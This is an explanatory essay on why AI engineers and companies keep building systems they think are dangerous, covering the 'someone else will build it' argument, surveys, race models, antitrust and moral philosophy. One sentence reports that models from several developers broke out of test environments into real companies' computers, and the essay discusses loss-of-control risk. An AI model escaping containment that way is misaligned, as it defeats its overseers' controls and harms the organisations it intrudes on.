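# Why engineers keep building AI they think is harmful: competition between developers and the effects of refusing

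## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

Many of the people who build advanced AI say that it may do great harm, and some say that it may kill everyone. The most prominent of them work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technologists and researchers signed an open letter about an "out-of-control race" to build ever more powerful systems. Two months later, according to Ethics Unwrapped's *Ethical AI*, more than 350 executives and engineers in the industry signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The companies kept building, and many builders say that stopping would achieve nothing because someone else would build the same thing.

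That reply can serve a person who is thinking of resigning or a company that is thinking of shutting a project down. Spelled out, it has three premises:

1. Someone will build the system, whoever abstains.
2. Whoever takes the abstainer's place will be no more careful.
3. Abstaining therefore costs the abstainer and helps nobody.

Even if someone else will build the system, it does not follow that refusing has no effect. Another engineer may take the job and do the same work with the same care, but the public may still have learned something from the refusal, or a colleague may have been moved to object. The counterfactual effect of refusing is what matters, meaning the difference between what happened and what would have happened had the person acted otherwise. Nobody can observe what would have happened, which is one reason the argument is hard to refute and easy to believe.

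### The builders' own explanations

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies systems such as ChatGPT, made this argument when he left Google in 2023 after a decade there. He told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have" (Prakash, 2023, *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google*). He was talking about his past work, which he said he regretted, and did not offer the argument as a reason to continue. He left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI.

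Elon Musk gave the same reason for building AI. He had once called it "far more dangerous than nukes", and said in June 2025 that he had dragged his feet for years before realising that "it's happening whether I do it or not". He preferred being a participant to being a spectator. The quotations appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, part of If Anyone Builds It, an online companion to a book arguing that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, would kill everyone.

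The fullest recent accounts come from Anthropic. Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He publicly described why his colleagues kept working. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and was writing in a personal capacity, named two causes, commercial incentives and developers' belief that they were in a race with less responsible rivals. In such a race, each developer gains by being first and can go faster by spending less on safety. Marks stays because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely.

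The Anthropic argument makes a stronger claim than Hinton's. Hinton supposed that somebody else would have done the same work, whereas on the view Coxon describes, somebody else would do it worse, so refusing is harmful. This claim needs more evidence, because a developer must know that it is more careful than its rivals, and every developer can believe that of itself. A developer may also become less careful over time. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that Coxon told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

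The argument can also confuse replacing a person with replacing a company. *If Anyone Builds It* describes a hypothetical OpenAI researcher who reasons that OpenAI would go on without her, and that Google would go on even if OpenAI closed. Both are claims about replacement, meaning that another person or firm would fill the refuser's place. But OpenAI can advertise for another engineer, while nobody can replace a whole company that way, and evidence for one claim is not evidence for the other.

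### Other reasons for staying

Competition is only one reason engineers keep building AI they think is harmful. A rough test for it is whether an engineer would stop if every rival did. Someone who builds only because others are building would stop, but one who is there for the salary or because the problem is fascinating would have no new reason to.

*Given Extinction Worries, Why Don't AI Researchers Quit?* (Eth, 2023) lists seven reasons why worried researchers carry on. Only one resembles the argument above: that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) is inevitable and will go better if they are involved. Other researchers think that their own work is harmless, or that AGI is far enough away for the work to be safe for now. Some are committed to science for its own sake. Some expect benefits large enough to outweigh even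 a risk of extinction, or expect AI to reduce other catastrophic risks, and a few would accept human extinction to get AGI. Those who think their own work is harmless are often right. A commenter under Eth's post pointed out that "AI researcher" is as broad a term as "energy researcher", and that someone can develop solar panels and warn about fossil fuels without being a hypocrite.

Hope for what AI could do and fear of rivals can also reinforce each other. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, Goedecke writes that many safety-minded researchers believe an AI able to end humanity could also save it, and that the first company to build a self-improving system will be able to stop all the others. On this view, a researcher who trusts her own methods has a duty to hurry.

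Money also gives engineers a reason to stay. Andrew Duca, founder of a tax-software company, told IT Brew in *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) that developers can earn six figures straight out of college and, with skill and hard work, seven, and that people paid that much will overlook a good deal. Unvested shares add to the incentive. Coxon left Anthropic after four months with no stock, because none vests until an employee has been there for six. According to Nolan's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026), the company was preparing a stock-market listing at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Employees with unvested shares therefore had a financial reason to wait a few months before leaving, regardless of what OpenAI or China did.

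The journalist Jasmine Sun, who has interviewed researchers at frontier developers off the record, described a similar mixture of motives to the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026: optimism, a conviction that technology takes its own course, and a wish to secure one's own future before automation creates a "permanent underclass". A few influential people told her that they did not much care whether humans stayed in charge, though she did not think this view was common inside the companies.

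People who do care about humanity's survival may still act on private reasons like these. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022), written mainly by the researcher Katja Grace, describes someone deciding whether to deploy the largest model yet. She thinks there is a 1% chance that this model is the dangerous one, and calling the project off would badly damage her career. If we assume she would lose her career entirely, she has reason to call it off only if she values the future of humanity more than a hundred times as much as her career. If she also believes that others would deploy a similar model anyway, the loss she can prevent is even smaller. In this example, "someone else will do it" makes her feel better about a choice she already had reason to make.

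An engineer's stated reason is weak evidence of her real one. The replacement argument is easy to give and excuses whoever gives it, so we should expect to hear it from the sincere and the insincere alike. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that AI researchers now often answer that China will build the technology if they do not, which is not what people said when OpenAI began, and that someone who believed this and dreaded both outcomes would at least raise the idea of a treaty. It guesses that the China answer sounds like a justification but was not anyone's original motive. Goedecke replies to the broader charge of insincerity that writers in these circles have been describing the same fears for about two decades, since long before there was any share price to inflate. That is good evidence that the fear is real, but not that fear of rivals keeps anyone at work. Coxon's forfeited shares are likewise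 good evidence of his own alarm, but his account of what motivates his former colleagues is second-hand.

The argument may still be right. A highly paid engineer who badly wants to stay may be correct that the company would fill her job within a month.

### How common the doubts are

"Harmful" here covers loss of control, weapons, surveillance and lost jobs. Loss of control, the gravest, means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people who run them, possibly to the point of human extinction. Marks pointed to a small-scale version, in which models from several developers broke out of test environments and into the computers of real companies. The effect of refusing to build depends on the harm. One reckless builder would be enough to cause an extinction, so a careful firm that abstains doesn't make anyone safer unless others abstain too. But if nobody builds a surveillance system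 for one city, the people of that city are spared it, whatever engineers do elsewhere.

Surveys of AI researchers seem to give different pictures of how worried the field is. The best-known series comes from AI Impacts, whose 2023 round had 2,778 respondents, recruited through their contributions to major conferences and journals. AI Impacts asked them for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Half said 5% or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. In the 2022 round, Nolan reports, the typical answer was 5%, but it was 10% when the question specified humans losing control of advanced AI. Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, so the wording evidently changed the answers considerably.

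In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked a different question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers, and they analysed 4,260 responses, 3,718 of which answered this question. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers lie in how people use it.

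The two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fraud and propaganda. The 3% also excludes "alignment and control", which O'Donovan and colleagues put in a separate category, with another 4%. O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts hides how unsure researchers are by asking them to forecast as though they had special knowledge of the future. Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method.

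The surveys' samples are a bigger problem than their wording for explaining why engineers stay. In O'Donovan's survey, 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and they answered two years before the break-ins that Marks describes. Neither survey gives a figure for the staff of frontier developers. The available evidence about those staff comes from people who volunteered their views, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the workforce agrees with them. Marks's impression is that senior employees are generally the most concerned. TheWrap (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 asking for the means to slow automated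 AI development.

The experts are less divided about lesser disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert on a panel polled in May and June 2026 saw a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage.

O'Donovan also found that about 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, while 24% disagreed. The claim that someone will build it therefore has a narrow majority among researchers, most of whom have no frontier model to defend. Yet two-thirds also thought that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, so many researchers evidently do not think inevitability excuses the builders.

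Among software developers generally, regret is much more common than refusal. IT Brew describes a 2024 survey of 421 developers, run for researchers in Oslo. Over half had regretted the social impact of some project at their current employer, and almost three-quarters said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, such as a security tool that surveils citizens.

### What refusing can do

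*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) provides the closest look at what engineers do with such doubts. It reports a survey of 115 software engineers with ethical concerns about their work and interviews with 21 of them. The participants were self-selected, so the results don't show how common any concern or response is. Participants raised military uses most often (17 people), then privacy, advertising and surveillance. Some engineers proposed technical fixes, or argued against a feature on grounds of cost and staffing because managers would listen to those arguments. Others worked slowly on purpose, asked for another project, threatened to quit, quit, or turned down the job. Those who stayed silent or gave in cited dependants, debts, fear of a bad reference, and visas that required them to leave the country if they lost the job.

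People who object to what their organisation does have two basic responses, which the economist Albert Hirschman called exit (leaving) and voice (trying to change it from within). A threat to resign uses the possibility of exit to strengthen voice. In Widder's interviews, voice worked best when people objected to bugs or single features, and worst when they objected to the business itself. An engineer at a payday lender thought complaining was pointless because he would be asking the founders to close the company, and they would tell him to leave. A researcher at a company founded to build superintelligence is in much the same position if they object to building it.

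Leaving can also weaken the voice of those who remain. Sarder and Fiesler (2022) warn that if ethically minded developers avoid companies with deep ethical problems, those problems become harder to fix. They quote Frances Haugen, who disclosed Facebook's internal research on harm to its users. She described a cycle in which Facebook struggled to hire and understaffed its projects, which led to scandals that made hiring harder still. By her account, refusals did deprive Facebook of labour, but the product also got worse.

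A refusal can make a difference in four ways, and a replacement cancels only some of them.

The most obvious effect of refusing is to remove labour from a project. One of Widder's respondents turned down a contract on ethical grounds, but "the company hired someone else", and he then wondered whether he should have taken the contract and done the work badly. Another engineer was the only competent developer on a shaky project and believed that his departure had ended it.

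Refusing can also inform managers or the public. One interviewee suggested that leaders may not know how their staff feel until someone makes a fuss. If Hinton's departure from Google had an effect, it was by informing the public, since his warning reached people whether or not Google replaced him.

A refusal can prompt others to act. Coxon ended his post by asking researchers at the companies whether they should keep their heads down "because 'it's happening anyway'" or call for different conditions, and Hubinger and Marks publicly backed parts of his account while keeping their jobs. Engineers also have more bargaining power when many refuse together. One of Widder's interviewees thought that managers who can ignore one resignation could not do without a large part of their staff.

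Finally, a refusal can change what gets built. A developer of hospital software refused to put patients at risk by rushing out an update, and told his manager to discipline or fire him. Management then reconsidered whether it needed the update. A machine-learning researcher argued that his team was too small to build software that identifies a face in a crowd, and steered it towards the easier task of checking whether two pictures show the same person. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), a study based on interviews with 40 developers, suggests that such opportunities are more common than developers notice, because they have some authority to intervene on ethical grounds and often do not realise how many ethical decisions they make. An engineer who resigns gives up that authority, which is an argument for staying, provided that she uses it.

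## Why each developer keeps going when all would rather slow down

A manager may share an engineer's fears and still refuse to slow a project, because rivals would carry on and the company would fall behind. If managers everywhere reason like this, every company keeps going, even if all of them would rather that everybody slowed down. This is a collective-action problem, in which all would be better off if all held back, but each has a reason not to hold back alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield described AI development this way in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), writing that each party "believes it is in their interest to defect rather than cooperate", where defecting means racing (quoted in Felstead, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, 2026).

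If a developer is better off racing whatever the others do, it will stop only if its incentives change. But if each developer races only because it expects the others to, changing that expectation may be enough.

### Two games

Imagine two companies that each decide whether to race or slow down, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows the payoffs for one company, and they are the same for the other.

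| | The rival slows | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The company slows | 3 | 0 |
| The company races | 4 in the prisoner's dilemma, 2.5 in the assurance game | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI companies, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both slowed down. For example, if its rival slows down, a company might get 4 points by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Racing gains a company 1 point either way, so both race and get 1 point each when they could have had 3, even if both understand the situation perfectly. Trust doesn't help, because a company that was certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

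A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice whatever the rival did. Someone outside the game has to collect the penalty, such as a government or a court enforcing a contract. Companies that face the same choice repeatedly can also punish each other. Suppose each slows until the other races, then races in every later round. A company that cheats gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 throughout. It does worse by cheating if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. But the companies must be able to see each other cheat, and the game must continue afterwards. If the first company to build superintelligence wins for good, its rivals have no later round in which to punish it.

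If the payoff of racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because what the winner builds would endanger the winner too, the game becomes an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back if, and only if, it is sufficiently confident that the other will. If a company puts the chance that its rival slows at *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 2.5*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + 1.5*p*. Slowing is better when 3*p* is greater than 1 + 1.5*p*, so *p* must be above two thirds. Two companies that each put the other's chance of slowing at 60% will both race, even though each would prefer that both slowed.

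The companies lack assurance, which they can get from inspectors, shared records or anything else that shows each company what the other is doing. Once each is more than two thirds confident that the other will slow down, nobody needs to enforce anything. Anthropic has made a conditional pledge that suits this game, saying that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In a prisoner's dilemma the pledge would be worthless, since Anthropic would gain by breaking it. Anyone who makes such a pledge sincerely must therefore think that they are in an assurance game, or that someone will punish cheats.

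The open letter of March 2023 asked every company to pause for six months but gave them no way to check on one another. No company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident that the others would follow, which would hold in an assurance game. But companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also have ignored the letter, so we can't tell from this episode which game they were in.

The table also shows that a company becomes more willing to slow down as it grows more confident that its rival will too. Raising the payoff for slowing down, together or alone, has the same effect, as does lowering the payoff for racing, together or alone. The payoffs for acting alone can matter as much as trust. If racing alone were worth 2 instead of 2.5, the company would need only 50% confidence that its rival would slow down. The same would be true if customers or governments rewarded caution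 enough to make slowing alone worth 0.5 instead of 0.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

The payoffs in these games are given, whereas in the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) the danger results from the teams' own choices. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. It succeeds with a probability equal to its own *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, so the losers' precautions make no difference.

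The number μ measures how much skill matters in the race compared with skipping precautions. A team can overtake a more skilled rival by dropping a few precautions when μ is small, but when μ is large, keeping them barely reduces the team's chance of winning.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

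In the simplest case, there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Suppose both have chosen the same safety level *s*, so each wins half the time, and one considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε.

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*. So the cut gains it ε*se*/μ.
- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, the chance of disaster rises by ε. So the cut costs it ε/2.

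The team has no reason to change its safety level when the gain and loss from changing it are equal, which happens at *s* = μ/(2*e*). The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(2*e*). If μ is at least 2*e*, both teams take full precautions and there is no disaster.

With μ = 1 and enmity *e* = 1, each team settles on a safety level of one half, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team's expected payoff is a quarter, but it would be a half if both took full precautions, so this is also a collective-action problem. Halving the enmity to 0.5 removes the danger.

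Adding teams makes disaster more likely. With *n* teams the safety level is μ/*ne*, so with μ and *e* both still at 1, five teams produce a disaster 80% of the time. Each team gains as much as before by skimping on safety, but it now wins only one race in five, so its own carelessness harms it less often.

Information also adds to the danger, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In the two-team case with μ and *e* at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team learns only its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. It is also 67% if everyone knows everyone's capability, because a leader with a close rival drops precautions to stay ahead. When enmity is lower, openness can be less dangerous than private knowledge. At *e* = 0.5, the formulas give 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know everyone's. Adding teams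 usually raises the risk, but it can reduce it if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking chances.

In the model, a team that quits can make disaster less likely even if someone else still builds the AI, which counts against the claim that quitting changes nothing. Suppose three teams know nothing of one another's capabilities, and μ and *e* are both 1. The chance of disaster is 67%. If one team closes and nobody replaces it, the chance falls to 50%. A developer can reply that it is more careful than its rivals and that its departure would leave the race to worse people. This version of the model can't settle that, because all the teams choose the same level of safety.

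These percentages aren't forecasts either. Nobody has measured μ or *e* for the AI industry, and the teams in the model choose only once, so they can't respond to each other.

### What later models change

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race between two states that learn as it goes on. In each period, a state can wait, deploy a weaker version of a technology that it understands well, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. A disaster harms both states. In the model, the danger depends on how hostile the trailing state is and how far behind it is. If it is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, it waits, and the risk rises if it catches up. If it is hostile and close enough to have a chance of winning, it gambles on technology it does not yet understand, and the leader may then take more risks to finish first. In that case, the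 risk falls if the trailing state catches up. Keeping a careful developer in the lead is therefore safest when its rivals are too far behind to gamble.

Stafford and colleagues also found that safety improvements can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, with fairly low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful version if each attempt carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Just above 17%, the laggard can hold back. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from slightly above 17% to slightly below it can therefore raise the overall chance of disaster, because it tempts the laggard to join in, though large improvements still help. This is a problem for people like Samuel Marks, who stay at frontier developers to do safety research, because a modest success could lead a company to deploy something it would otherwise have withheld.

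Han and others asked in *To regulate or not* (2019) when a race of this sort leads to unsafe development. In their model, a developer that ignores safety moves faster but risks a setback that wipes out its own gains. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives payoffs for a similar game, which lasts nine rounds on average. Two companies that are always safe get 59 each, while two that are always unsafe get 68 each if they escape disaster. An unsafe company facing a safe one gets 121.6 if it escapes, and the safe one gets 5.4.

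If companies are either always safe or always unsafe, their choice depends on the chance that an unsafe company loses everything. Below 51.5%, only unsafe play is stable. Between 51.5% and 92.1%, the companies are in an assurance game, where it is stable for both to be safe or for both to be unsafe. Above 92.1%, only safe play is stable. Once the risk passes about 13%, two unsafe companies would gain from regulation that made them both safe, because their expected payoff, 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster, is less than the 59 they would get by both being safe.

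| Chance that an unsafe company loses everything | What the companies do | What would help them |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both race, and gain by it | Nothing: a safety rule would cost them money |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both race, and lose by it | A penalty for racing |
| 51.5% to 92.1% | Both race or both stay safe | Assurance about the other |
| Above 92.1% | Both stay safe | Nothing: they already hold back |

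The table covers only the companies. If a disaster would also harm the public, a regulator has good reason to act in the top row as well.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the race to AGI as one in which the risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone cancels out of each competitor's decision. Suppose a company is sure that its rival will build the system, and thinks that either company's version would be equally likely to kill everyone. The risk then lowers the value of racing and of holding back by the same amount, so it gives the company no reason to stop. A person can therefore sincerely believe that a technology may end the world and still hurry to build it. This reasoning fails if the rival would stop too, because holding back would then prevent the catastrophe.

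In the newest model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two profit-seeking firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, more slowly than AI capabilities can. When the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pacing means developing AI no faster than safety research allows.

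Whether the firms race or pace depends on how large that risk is. When it is low, only racing is stable. In a middle range, both racing and pacing are stable, as in an assurance game. When it is high, the firms pace and a permanent race is not stable. If the risk per unit of time is constant once the firms have passed the safety line, the boundaries between these ranges are (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how fast its profit shrinks with its rival's. The lower boundary is the profit growth each firm gives up when both pace, and the upper one is what a firm gives up by pacing while its rival races. With *g* = ½, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

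In the middle range, a firm can lose by slowing down first. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where a leader slows down, its rival keeps racing, and the leader has to start racing again once the rival draws level. The leader ends up with a payoff of 0.3396, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have had by racing all along. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show that a failed attempt to slow down need not be ruinous.

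Fudenberg and Koh find that openness helps sustain pacing. A firm that can hide its newest models can build up a lead before its rival notices, and in much of the middle range pacing survives only if that delay is short. Armstrong and colleagues find the opposite because the teams in their model make one irreversible choice. Those teams can learn how close the race is, but they can't respond to a rival that cheats. AI companies adjust their plans all the time, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result seems the better guide for them, at least when they are trying to keep an agreement.

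### Whether AI is such a race

Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks much of this discussion wrongly treats the fact that companies are racing as evidence that racing is good for them. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities that each haul a wooden horse through their gates before their enemies can get one, without knowing whether it holds treasure or soldiers. In an ordinary arms race, the side that pulls ahead gets the advantage, but *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity* (Grace, 2023) argues that with advanced AI the winner may be the AI itself. If winning would probably destroy a company, it should not race even if it has no rivals.

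*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how likely disaster must be before building superintelligence alone is worse than nobody building it. If nobody builds it, the payoff is 0. A side that builds it alone gains *W* if all goes well and loses *D* if the AI escapes control, which happens with probability *q*. The expected payoff from building alone is therefore (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is less than 0 when *q* is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). If *D* is nine times *W*, this threshold is 10%, and if *D* is 99 times *W*, it is 1%. Above the threshold, the race is an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does too.

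The worse it would be to lose, the surer each side must be that the other will pause before it should pause too, though the threshold stays the same. Suppose *W* = 1 and *D* = 9, losing is as bad as winning is good, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. At a 12% chance of doom, a side should pause only if it is more than 81% sure that the other will. At 20%, it needs to be only 44% sure. If losing were five times as bad, it would need to be 71% sure at 20%. So an agreement may be possible just above the threshold but very hard to reach between rivals who greatly fear each other's victory.

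According to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk of doom at 10% or more. If they also think doom is at least nine times as bad as winning is good, they are at or above the threshold and should want a mutual pause.

But the players disagree about the risk, and each acts on its own estimate, so one confident company can keep a worried one racing. If one company puts the chance of doom at 5% and the other at 20%, with the payoffs as before, the first expects to gain 0.5 by building alone. It is in a prisoner's dilemma and builds regardless of what the other does. The second would much prefer that both paused, but it can't expect that. It expects −1.8 from joining the race and −2.6 from staying out, so it joins. Estimates vary widely in the surveys of AI researchers, and President Trump has called the idea that AI will take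 over the world a hoax.

They may also disagree about what winning is worth. A commenter under the post pointed out that for an individual leader, building superintelligence quickly could mean living more or less for ever instead of dying of old age. Governments may weigh the risks differently. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed intolerable.

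These reasons explain why someone who accepts Grace's argument might race anyway, but they do not always justify racing. The worried company in the example assumed that joining the race would leave the chance of doom at 20%. If competition led both companies to cut corners, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, and raised the chance to 30%, joining would be worth −2.7, while staying out would still be worth −2.6. The company would then do better to stay out, even though its rival was certain to build.

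Because the two sides disagree about the risk, the worried side can also try to persuade its rivals. If a rival is racing because it thinks the risk is 5%, evidence that the risk is 20% could change its mind. In a true prisoner's dilemma with known payoffs, arguing with a rival would be pointless. Grace complains that people who call AI an arms race tend to give up on persuading or coordinating with others because they assume the others are bound to race.

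### Antitrust law and foreign rivals

Even if the leading American companies agreed about the risk and wanted to slow down together, antitrust law might stop them. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade, and courts ordinarily condemn an agreement between competitors to limit output without asking whether it had a good purpose. Felstead argues that a joint pause could look like such an agreement. Companies could plead safety, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where engineers had banned competitive bidding on the ground that price competition would endanger the public. Felstead allows that a court might be more lenient where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a company would have to weigh the risk of years of litigation and possible triple damages.

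Any company may lawfully decide to slow down by itself. The legal risk comes from agreeing with other companies to slow down. Companies would use such an agreement to set up penalties for cheating, which are the remedy in a prisoner's dilemma, or verification, which is the remedy in an assurance game. Either one would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had made a deal.

The expected legal cost of slowing together can turn the assurance game above into a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, slowing together is worth 3 to each company and racing alone is worth 2.5. If the risk of being sued lowers the value of slowing together by 0.25, each company needs to be 80% sure that the other will slow down, instead of 67%. If it lowers the value by more than 0.5, racing alone is worth more than slowing together, and each company does better by racing whatever the other does.

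On September 18, 2026, less than a week after the heads of four leading companies publicly favoured slowing down, subscribers to their chatbots sued the companies. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs object to an agreement to slow down together, but not to each company slowing down individually. Companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. The Trump administration dismissed the request as an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

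That suspicion is reasonable, since established firms do profit from agreeing not to compete. In Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026), Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it a blessing that America has at least five frontier developers that keep overtaking one another. But in most versions of the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, five developers would be more dangerous than two.

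Antitrust law has not prevented all cooperation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese attempts to copy their models, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also tested the safety of each other's models in 2025, but only models already public. The International Center for Law & Economics suggests that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased ones. Rivals would most need to inspect those unreleased models if hidden progress undermines pacing. Congress could remove most of the difficulty by requiring companies to stop at specified danger levels, since obeying a statute is not a conspiracy. Felstead thinks this is the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

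An American statute would not bind a Chinese company, so if two American companies both slow down, a foreign rival might take the lead and leave them with 0. If the chance of that is one in six, slowing together is worth 2.5 to each, the same as racing alone. Any greater chance turns their assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, however much they trust each other. (This assumes that a company racing alone would stay ahead of the foreign rival.) Whether slowing down is worthwhile for American companies therefore depends heavily on the size of their lead.

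The same lead makes an international agreement harder to reach, because a country gains little by joining an agreement that it expects to keep it permanently behind. Amodei's proposal for pacing included slowing China's progress and widening the American lead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The state newspaper China Daily replied that a global safety framework without China was "not quite global".

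*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the country that is behind gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leading country shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions both sides keep to the pact without anyone to enforce it, because each would lose by breaking it. The leader has to be willing to give up part of its advantage.

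## Whether one engineer's refusal changes anything

Companies and governments can bargain with each other about slowing down, but a single engineer can only refuse a job. The best-known example of that choice is George, a chemist in Bernard Williams's *Against Utilitarianism* (1973). George has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and a wife whose job is straining the family. An older colleague offers him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The colleague isn't keen on it either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that if George refuses, the post will certainly go to another young chemist who has no such scruples and will push the research harder.

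Consequentialists judge an act by its results. Utilitarians, the consequentialists Williams had in mind, judge those results by how well off they leave everyone. On the facts as given, utilitarians must tell George to take the job, because his family gets an income and the weapons research goes more slowly than it would under his rival. Jacob Coxon attributed the same reasoning to his former colleagues at Anthropic, saying they think somebody less responsible would take their place.

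Williams objected that this reasoning ignores the special responsibility a person has for his own actions. If George refuses the job and the keen young chemist does harm in it, a utilitarian counts that harm against refusing exactly as if George had done it himself. Williams said this leaves out integrity, by which he meant something closer to wholeness than to honesty. People act from commitments that make up their lives. If George must drop his whenever someone else's plans change which choice has the best overall outcome, other people's projects determine what he does.

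The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* explains that Williams used George's case to object to how utilitarians reach their answers, though readers often take it as a case where utilitarianism gives the wrong answer. In a companion case, where a man can save nineteen captives by shooting the twentieth himself, Williams supposed that the utilitarian answer was right. So integrity doesn't oblige George to refuse. An engineer whose deepest commitment is to making AI safe may act with integrity by staying at a frontier developer. Her decision would be harder to reconcile with Williams's view if her only reason for staying was what the next applicant would do.

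A utilitarian might try to justify George's refusal by counting less direct effects, such as the guilt he would feel in the job or the example he would set by turning it down. Williams thought neither would change the conclusion. He argued that if taking the job is right, the guilt is irrational and a utilitarian should discount it, and that George is too obscure to set an example to anyone. The point about obscurity doesn't apply as well to employees of frontier developers. Newspapers on several continents covered Coxon's resignation, so a utilitarian should count the effect of his example.

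In Williams's example, George also knows that a rival exists, will take the job if George refuses it, and will be keener to do the work. A real engineer has to guess at all of this.

### How much of a worker the market replaces

Economists have a standard way to make a first estimate of how much one engineer's refusal changes. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* uses it to estimate how many extra jobs are created when one more person enters an occupation. The answer is always between zero and one. When one person withdraws, the number of jobs falls by the same amount. (80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do as much good as they can, many of them in the effective altruism movement.)

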